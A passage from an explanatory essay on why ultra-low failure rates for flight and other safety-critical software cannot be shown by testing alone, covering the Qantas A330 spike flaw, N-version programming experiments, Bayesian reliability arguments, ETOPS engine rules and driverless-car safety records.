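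Three units measured the aircraft's angle of attack, and one of them had begun to send brief false readings, or spikes. The flight-control computers normally used the average of the first two units' readings and compared all three. If either of the first two differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading as valid. This blocked nearly every spike, but a second spike exactly 1.2 seconds after the first got through, and the computers commanded the nose down to correct a high angle of attack that did not exist.

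The same measuring unit had produced spikes for half an hour on a flight in September 2006 without affecting the flight path. The program had the same flaw on both flights, and only the timing of the spikes differed.

Airbus had developed the software to Level 1 of DO-178A, the strictest of its three levels. The flaw came from a late change. A test flight in December 1991 had revealed a different problem with the original method, which Airbus had carried over from the A320, and Airbus added the 1.2-second rule in the redesign that fixed it. Regulators would not generally have looked closely at such a change.

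Airbus had identified the right failure condition in its safety assessment, a false reading that pushes the nose down. It found only one way this could happen, which was for two units to give wrong data at the same time, and calculated a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. That figure may well have been correct for two units, but a single faulty unit caused the accident. The AND gate in the fault tree held only if the software rejected bad data from one unit. The 777's accelerometers also depended on software to exclude a failed part. When software manages redundancy, giving the software a failure rate of zero assumes that the redundancy works.

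The ATSB doubts that a better general requirement would have helped. Airbus already believed that the method could handle any fault in a single unit. A specific requirement to withstand repeated spikes would probably have exposed the flaw, but nobody would have written one without already suspecting the problem. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the method responded to all kinds of input, especially when it switched back from the stored value to live readings.

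By 2009, A330s and the closely related A340s had flown 28 million hours with this one accident of its kind, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB notes that this is within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, the category Airbus had assigned. It is 36 times Airbus's own stricter target of 10⁻⁹. But a single event is consistent with any rate from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so this record is not enough to determine whether the software met either figure.

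The accident counts more clearly against the first of Rushby's two explanations. A probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁹ would mean that only one program in a billion has a dangerous fault. The industry has written far fewer than a billion programs to the strictest level, and a fault in at least one of them led to more than a hundred injuries. The accident does not quite refute the figure directly, because Airbus used an older edition of the standard and the failure was hazardous rather than catastrophic. A figure of 10⁻⁴ is easier to believe, because one known case among several thousand programs would be unsurprising.

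On both flights, other parts of the system limited the harm. The 777's flight computer compared the false accelerations with values from a backup unit, which softened the first pitching movement. During development, Boeing had concluded from its analysis that such false values could not occur and that the comparison was unnecessary, but kept it anyway. On the A330, the computers detected a fault after the second pitch-down and switched to a simpler mode with fewer automatic corrections. Airbus then changed how the software filtered the readings, and Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009, according to the ATSB. DO-178A had warned that for some critical systems, such as electronic flight controls, disciplined software development might not be enough without other system safeguards.

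## How much testing a very small failure rate requires

Regulators accept a development standard for flight software partly because no feasible test could demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### The failure-free test formula

If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To show that the rate is below a limit λ₀, engineers ask how easily a system exactly at the limit could have passed the test by luck. They make the test long enough to keep that chance down to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

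e^(−λ₀T) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀

GS Yuasa rearranged the same formula to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate of its battery cells from their failure-free record. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the test must last about three times the average time between failures at that limit.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | On one unit | On 100 units |
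|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Even at 50 per cent confidence, the failure rate in the last row requires 690 million hours of testing without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, one failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. If the developers correct the fault, they have a new program and must start the test again. For equipment that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, testing is counted in demands instead of hours. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure.

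The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test has the same mix of circumstances as real use, and that the checks detect every failure. If the circumstances that trigger a fault are a hundred times rarer in the test than in service, the true rate could be a hundred times the calculated limit. If the checks detect only half of all failures, the test has to be twice as long. If they cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, a longer test will not reveal it.

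### Butler and Finelli on finding and fixing faults

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of reasoning to flight software. They used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this target would run an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but they thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

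A program that runs ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so the target allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Butler and Finelli considered whether developers could approach this figure by removing bugs one at a time and using a reliability growth model to predict the rest of the decline from the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in that experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Each remaining bug causes failures less often than those before it, so most of the testing time is spent waiting for the last few to appear.

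Butler and Finelli concluded that the industry must either relax its requirements to levels that tests can verify or give up measuring whether software meets them, and they found neither option appealing.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

The classical formula gives the chance that a bad system would pass the test. A regulator is more likely to want to know the chance that the system being tested will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated this second chance with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (beliefs about the failure rate before the test) and updates it using the results.

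Their starting point was near-ignorance, which an analyst can represent by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates have become implausible, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by then. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

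No prior represents ignorance perfectly. Another common prior, which gives more weight to low rates, raises the even chance to 71 per cent and the chance of surviving a million hours to about 3 per cent. The choice of prior therefore matters, but under either one a test of a few thousand hours is not evidence about a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, including growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they say that combining these sources supports stronger claims than any one of them does, but the claims are often still several orders of magnitude too weak. In those cases, society could use the system with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly accept a less demanding target, at least at first.

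Other writers often say the pair set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the pair deny this. The failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, and a reactor protection program a few lines long is easier to assess than an air traffic control network. Requirements have become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. Twenty years later, the requirement for a proposed British reactor was 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating this by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, would take three billion simulated emergencies.

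Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but that does not make other evidence any stronger. Some defenders of DO-178B have nonetheless cited the 1993 argument to claim that regulators are right to certify software without such a demonstration, because nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini rightly reject this claim.

### Faster testing and simulation

Computers are now cheap enough to weaken the argument that this much testing costs too much. If engineers ran 100,000 copies of a flight program on emulators (software that imitates the aircraft's computer), each at ten times normal speed, they would accumulate three billion hours of testing in about four months. Butler and Finelli had already shown that faster testing can help with systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, even their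 target takes only 16 days of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time.

Engineers can also save time by testing only unusual events. If a program could fail only when ice blocks a sensor, and such a blockage happens once in 1,000 flight hours, each simulated blockage would represent 1,000 hours. Three million simulated blockages would then be enough. But the engineers would need to know that blockages are no more frequent than assumed, and that the program cannot fail at any other time.

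Simulated hours must also differ from one another, since a deterministic program will handle the same flight in the same way each time. The software that generates the flights has to produce every dangerous combination of conditions at least as often as it occurs in service. Suppose it omits one combination that makes the program fail once in 50 million flight hours. The true failure rate is then at least 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twenty times the usual target, and the simulation will never reveal it, however long it runs. To rule this out, engineers would have to show that everything missing from the simulation causes less than one failure in a billion hours, which is as hard as the original problem. To expose the fault in the Qantas A330, a simulation of its sensors would have needed to include two spikes exactly 1.2 seconds apart, which nobody at Airbus had thought of.

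Engineers also have to check whether each output is correct. Three billion hours at ten outputs a second produces about 10¹⁴ outputs, far too many for people to check, so engineers need an automatic checker, known as a test oracle. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once simulation supplies enough hours, doubts about the oracle and the testing equipment become the main limit on confidence. Some developers have proposed writing a second version of the program and treating agreement between the two as proof that both are right, but this works only if the versions seldom make the same mistake.

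### Independently written versions

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show why the idea is attractive. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ such failures per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

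The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of another program that had already gone through several million.

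Individually, the versions were reliable: six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per test. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected if versions with the same failure rates had failed independently. Chance is not a credible explanation for a difference this large. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

As far as the experimenters could tell, the students did not copy one another either. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected versions from both universities. In one such fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is mathematically equivalent, but rounding can produce a different answer in borderline cases. In another, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points.

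Versions can fail together even when their authors make their mistakes independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model of this effect in 1985. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. The probability that two versions both fail on that input is θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

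The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and the chance of two versions failing together is then the same as for independent failures. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard input, and the other inputs cause no failures. Each version then fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

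### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Avizienis argued that the results reflected a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers instead of the rigorous method his group had developed. In his group's own experiment, the developers removed 82 faults from six versions before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

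Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates nor a statistical test of independence. The group's 64-page specification also prescribed much of the design, which Knight and Leveson think left the programmers little room to differ. They also note that their own versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that did report failure rates.

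Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics is a later experiment led by NASA, which also found that failures were not independent. The experiment used a development method close to UCLA's to produce its 20 versions, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The critics' doubts about students and small programs remain fair, but they also apply to UCLA's experiments. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications.

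Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment counted a system as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed, which a voter could detect. Knight and Leveson answer that a system with no usable output has still failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely. Flight controls that must keep working cannot be disconnected this way.

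Extra versions did reduce failure rates in the experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, taking the majority of three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 600. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30.

But engineers cannot safely assume such a factor for a much more reliable system. Its versions, like the two flight-control channels described earlier, could fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that if the joint failure rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Experiments on fairly unreliable programs can show that versions do not fail independently, but no experiment of feasible length can establish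 independence at the failure rates that matter for aircraft.

Cost used to discourage developers from writing several versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software researcher's blog, The Shape of Code, reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. Cheaper versions allow larger experiments, but some inputs will still be harder than others. Versions from one model may also share errors.

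### What prior confidence can add

Engineers who have reviewed a program's design and development already have evidence of its reliability before they test it. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account, but it normally needs a complete prior, with a weight for every possible failure rate. Rushby and colleagues note that such a prior is hard to obtain and hard to justify to a certifier.

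In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only a belief that he or she can defend, and the analyst finds the worst result consistent with it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who makes a single such claim. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent sure that a program fails on at most one demand in 10,000. In the worst case, the program always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.01, a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt.

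A modest test removes most of this penalty, since a program that always fails would fail on the first demand. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is a faulty program that fails about once in 1,000 demands. The overall probability of failure then falls to roughly one in 10,000, close to what the expert claimed.

Rushby and colleagues predict future flights using a worst-case result that Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo published in 2013. The engineer supplies only a probability that the program has no dangerous faults, and the analyst assigns all the remaining probability to the single failure rate that gives the worst prediction. That rate is low enough for a faulty program to have survived so far but high enough for it to fail later. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the program has no dangerous faults, the result is the 97 per cent chance of repeating a failure-free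 record described earlier. The chance of no failures over a period ten times as long as the record is still about 93 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when the analyst starts from near-ignorance.

The gain is much smaller when a regulator wants confidence in a particular failure rate. Let p be the prior probability that the program has no dangerous faults. The worst case now puts all the doubt just above the limit λ₀, where a test has most difficulty detecting it. The number of failure-free hours needed becomes

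T = ln[C(1 − p) / (p(1 − C))] / λ₀

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and 95 per cent confidence, a prior confidence of 50 per cent that the system meets the limit reduces the required test only from 3.0 to 2.9 billion hours. A prior of 90 per cent reduces it to about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years on one unit. A prior of 95 per cent already provides the required confidence, so the engineer needs no test. A feasible test of 10,000 hours would raise 90 per cent confidence by about one part in a million. It could rule out a rate of 10⁻³ per hour but could hardly distinguish 10⁻⁹ from zero.

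The prior in this formula must also be the probability that the program has no faults, or at least that its failure rate is far below the limit. If the engineer is 90 per cent sure only that the rate is below the limit of 10⁻⁹, then in the worst case the good programs have rates just below it and the bad ones just above. No realistic test can tell them apart, so the engineer's confidence stays at 90 per cent.

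A regulator could instead ask for the expected failure rate, which averages over the possibility that the program is perfect and is easier to reduce. After t failure-free hours, it is at most about 0.04/t if the prior probability of perfection is 90 per cent and 0.004/t if it is 99 per cent, compared with 1/t from near-ignorance. Reaching an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 40 million or 4 million failure-free hours respectively. A large fleet could fly the smaller total in little more than a year, but a manufacturer could not do so before approval.

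The tenfold difference between those totals comes entirely from the prior, and there is little evidence for choosing between 90 and 99 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry does not record how often properties that developers have mathematically "proved" turn out to be false. They also report that users of IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, still disagree about what following its recommended practices shows about a system's reliability.

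## What operating records show about airliners, engines and driverless cars

An airline fleet soon flies far more hours than any manufacturer could test before approval. Those hours can provide enough evidence to settle some safety claims but almost none about others, depending mainly on how often the event in question happens.

### Airliner accident rates

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million. Its average for the five years to 2025 was 1.27. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures, or about 1.09 per million. Boeing counts only large jets built outside Russia and China, and it excludes non-fatal injuries from turbulence.

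Most of these accidents were not crashes. Of the 36 that Boeing counted, ten were tail strikes on landing and only three were fatal. The fleet flew 78.3 million hours that year, so the fatal accident rate was about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

The list omits the deadliest crash of the year, in which an Air India 787 came down just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. Boeing excludes accidents classified as "unknown or undetermined", and the international group that classifies accidents still had this one in that category when Boeing published its figures. Including it would raise the fatal accident rate to 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and give the 787 its first hull loss (an aircraft damaged beyond economic repair).

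Only some accidents test the predictions of a system safety assessment. Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents for 2016 to 2025 and classifies five of them mainly as failures of a system, component or engine. This count depends on judgment. The five include the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash, but Boeing shows no fatal system failures for airlines based in Asia, so it must have classified the Lion Air crash differently.

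### What a fleet can show about one failure condition

Suppose aircraft of one type have flown 100 million hours without any of them losing all its flight controls. The formula for failure-free tests then gives, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of such failures below 3.0 ÷ 10⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This upper bound is thirty times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The jets in Boeing's count have flown a total of 1.969 billion hours since 1959, but the target requires three billion. Even if no jet had ever suffered the condition, and all the designs were alike in this respect, those hours would support the 10⁻⁹ claim with only 86 per cent confidence.

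The same 100 million hours are much better evidence about the combined rate of catastrophic failures than about any single failure condition. Suppose the type has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each occurring exactly at its target rate. Their combined rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the fleet should have had about ten catastrophes. If it has had none, the combined rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95 per cent confidence. The average condition must then be well within its target, although any single one could still occur at up to thirty times its target rate.

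Service experience can also refute a figure much sooner than it can confirm one, as the two 787 battery failures did within 52,000 hours.

### Engine shutdowns and long flights on two engines

Engines stop in flight often enough for airlines to measure the rate, and regulators have based rules on it. In 1953 US regulators required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport. They exempted three-engined aircraft in 1964. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the agency began to let twin-engined airliners fly up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988, if their engines were reliable enough. The abbreviation ETOPS, for extended operations, dates from this period.

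Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to part 25, a manufacturer can qualify a combination of aircraft and engine after 250,000 engine hours in service. The engine shutdown rate, averaged over 12 months across the world fleet, must be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants. The last column below assumes that the two engines fail independently.

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Independent double failures per flight hour |
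|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with corrective actions to reach 0.02 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ at 0.02 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ for a five-hour diversion |

CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still showed the same 120-minute threshold as of its last update check in September 2026. A separate rule requires the world fleet, once approved, to keep its rate at 0.02 for approvals of up to 180 minutes and at 0.01 for longer ones.

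A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per engine hour, so one of the two engines stops at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The remaining engine then has to run for three hours, and its probability of stopping in that time is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives the 180-minute figure of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

EASA uses a slightly more detailed formula:

p = 2 × C(T − t) × Mt ÷ T

T is the length of the flight in hours, t is the length of the diversion, C is the shutdown rate in cruise and M is the rate for an engine working hard on its own. EASA takes C as half the overall rate and M as twice the overall rate, so the two adjustments cancel, leaving only the factor (T − t)/T. This factor allows for the last part of the flight, when the destination is closer than the diversion limit. For a ten-hour flight, it reduces 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

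For diversions of up to 180 minutes, EASA limits the rate of losing all thrust from independent causes to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. It started from a fatal accident rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for modern jets and allotted 1 per cent of this to such losses. For longer diversions it applies the usual limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

These thresholds are practical because fleet records can show whether engines meet them. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, a manufacturer should see about five shutdowns in the qualifying 250,000 engine hours. Five shutdowns are consistent with true rates from about 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours, so the first estimate is rough. It soon improves, because a fleet of 500 twins that each fly 4,000 hours a year would have about 80 shutdowns a year. Even if that fleet spent all its time three hours from an airport, it would average one independent double failure in about 200 years.

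### Eastern 855

On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011, a three-engine jet, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil. According to the NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), mechanics had installed all three detectors without their O-ring seals, and oil leaked from every engine.

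The crew shut down the centre engine when its oil pressure fell, and turned back. Within eight minutes the oil gauges for all three engines read zero. The crew blamed the instruments because the captain thought the chance of all three engines running out of oil was "one in millions". Five minutes later another engine stopped, and the third stopped five minutes after that. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the centre engine. They landed at Miami on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

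The captain would have been far too cautious if the engine failures had been independent. At today's threshold of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the probability of all three engines failing independently on a one-hour flight would be (2 × 10⁻⁵)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The third engine should have made the aircraft safer than a twin, but it gave no protection against a mistake that the mechanics made on all three engines.

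The NTSB found that between September 1981 and May 1983 the airline had 12 earlier cases of oil loss on the same engine model, eight of which led to the shutdown of one engine. A shutdown rate counts each of those eight the same as a shutdown caused by a worn bearing. The cause matters more than the count here, because a mechanic who forgets a seal on one engine may well forget it on the next. The FAA now requires manufacturers that qualify through service experience to list each shutdown with its cause.

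The FAA also tells airlines to avoid doing the same work on both engines in one visit, such as replacing both chip detectors, to "preclude common cause human failure modes". If an airline cannot avoid this, it should use separate mechanics or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work, and then verify the result before the aircraft flies far from an airport.

Even with these precautions, the calculated double-failure rate does not predict how often double failures will happen. EASA notes that propulsion accidents have come mainly from other sources, including failures with a common cause, engine failures that the crew mishandled, and engines that threw out debris. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a leak drained its fuel, and it glided to the Azores. In 2008 ice in the fuel system cut the thrust of both engines on a British Airways 777 just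 short of Heathrow. EASA's *Chapter I General Considerations* warns that maintenance practices may invalidate findings the agency made when it certified the design.

### Downer's explanation of airliner safety

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that service experience is the real basis for confidence in airliners. He agrees with Butler and Finelli that tests cannot run long enough to demonstrate such low failure rates. He also objects that somebody has to judge whether a test is realistic enough. To check that an engine can survive a flock of birds, for example, its manufacturer fires dead birds into it, and somebody has to decide how many birds to use, how heavy they should be and how fast to fire them.

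Even competent, honest engineers will get some of these judgments wrong. Downer calls the result a rational accident, one caused by a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. His best-known example is the Aloha Airlines 737 that lost part of its roof. Better management cannot prevent all such accidents, because nobody did anything a good manager would have corrected.

Airliners nevertheless crash very rarely. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and airlines flying many copies for decades. Investigators study the accidents, and later aircraft keep both the old design and the corrections. The evidence that a new airliner is safe therefore comes mostly from the record of its predecessors. He concludes that regulators have no comparable evidence for very low failure rates in technologies such as nuclear reactors, which are few and differ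 from one another.

Boeing's figures for successive generations of the 737 fit this account fairly well.

| 737 generation | Hull losses | Hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 103 | 1.76 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 68 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 23 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

The last row alone does not show a reversal. With only two events, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.03 to 1.0, and both crashes involved the same software. The table also cannot separate the effect of design from that of everything else that improved over those decades, including pilot training, navigation and the equipment that warns crews of high ground.

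The operating record of a small fleet is limited evidence of its safety. Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident before one crashed near Paris in July 2000. The fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so that single crash raised its fatal accident rate from zero to more than ten per million flights.

### The case for certification

Rushby and colleagues give certification a larger role than Downer does, because they argue that a service record can support strong conclusions only if the development process has already given some confidence in the software. Passengers on the first thousand flights of a new type also need some reason to trust the aircraft before it has a service record.

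Another rival explanation comes from the study of high-reliability organisations, which Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others began at Berkeley in the 1980s. They attributed the unusual safety of aircraft carriers and air traffic control to how people work: constant training, overlapping checks and readiness to report mistakes. Airlines do many of these things, so Downer's emphasis on aircraft design could understate their effect.

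ETOPS is a useful test of the disagreement. The FAA allows "Early ETOPS" approval before an aircraft has carried any passengers, and the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. The manufacturer must show how it has kept relevant problems on its earlier aircraft from recurring, fly long simulated diversions, and track and resolve faults. EASA's version requires 3,000 simulated flights on an engine with deliberately unbalanced rotors.

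The 777's later success suggests that work before approval can be enough. But 3,000 simulated flights without a failure would show only that the engine stops less than once in 1,000 flights. Showing a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours would take about 150,000 hours without a failure. The rest of the evidence has to come from the engine's resemblance to earlier ones and the lessons from their failures, which is largely Downer's point.

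His argument is weaker where it relies on the idea of a stable design. The 787's fuselage is mostly composite instead of aluminium, but the aircraft is still a tube with two engines under its wings. A supporter can therefore attribute a good record to what stayed the same or a bad one to what changed. The theory needs a way to decide in advance which changes are large enough to make past evidence unreliable. EASA does this crudely for ETOPS. It normally wants 100,000 engine hours of service for a new propulsion system and 50,000 for a derivative, and adjusts both figures according to how much the designs have in common.

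### How many miles a driverless car needs

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used American crash rates from 2013 to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20 per cent lower |
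|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third and fourth columns assume 95 per cent confidence, and the last also assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

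The longest of these times depends on how much safer the cars are. A car that is 20 per cent safer has a death rate close to the human one, so telling the two apart requires data on a great many deaths. If driverless cars had 80 per cent fewer deaths, they would average one in about 460 million miles, and a record of one death in 435 million miles would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Fleets have also grown, and 2,500 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 435 million miles in about three and a half years.

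### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo cars were in 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. They were also in 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo was reporting similar reductions.

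Insurance claims provide a partial check. In a 2024 study covering 25.3 million miles, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. There were two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Claims depend on who is liable, so they leave out many crashes in which somebody else hit a Waymo car. The advantage was only slightly smaller when the study compared Waymo's cars with recent models that have automatic braking and similar aids.

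Waymo's staff took part in both studies. Outsiders can repeat much of the crash analysis, because companies must report crashes to American regulators, who publish the reports, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised the federal road safety agency, reached a less favourable conclusion from earlier Californian data, finding that driverless cars had more crashes per mile than human drivers.

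Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a crash. Driverless-car companies must report minor bumps that two human drivers would settle between themselves. The federal agency estimates that police records miss about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. Comparisons of injury crashes are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons of all crashes, and they show the largest advantage for Waymo. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on the streets where it operates.

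### Deaths

Tens of millions of miles of driving produce enough injury crashes for a comparison, but too few deaths. Waymo cars driving themselves were involved in two fatal crashes in the 127 million miles to September 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a stopped Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Nothing in press accounts indicates that Waymo's software caused either crash.

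Americans suffered about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes is higher, at roughly 1.9 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 2.4 fatal crashes over the 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars were involved in two, so their true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to three times the human rate.

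An analyst could instead count only deaths that the software caused, apparently none. The upper limit is then 3.0 ÷ 127 million miles, or about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the 1.26 figure, so it does not show that the software is safer, even though the comparison is too generous to the software because the 1.26 figure covers deaths from every cause.

The large fall in serious injuries makes a large fall in deaths likely, since both come from collisions and slower collisions cause fewer of each. This inference would fail if the software had a rare fault with unusually severe results, because such a fault would barely change the injury statistics.

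Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, had such a fault. In April 2023 it reported 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. That October, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for a million-mile record to have revealed the fault.

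### The human benchmark and the choice of roads

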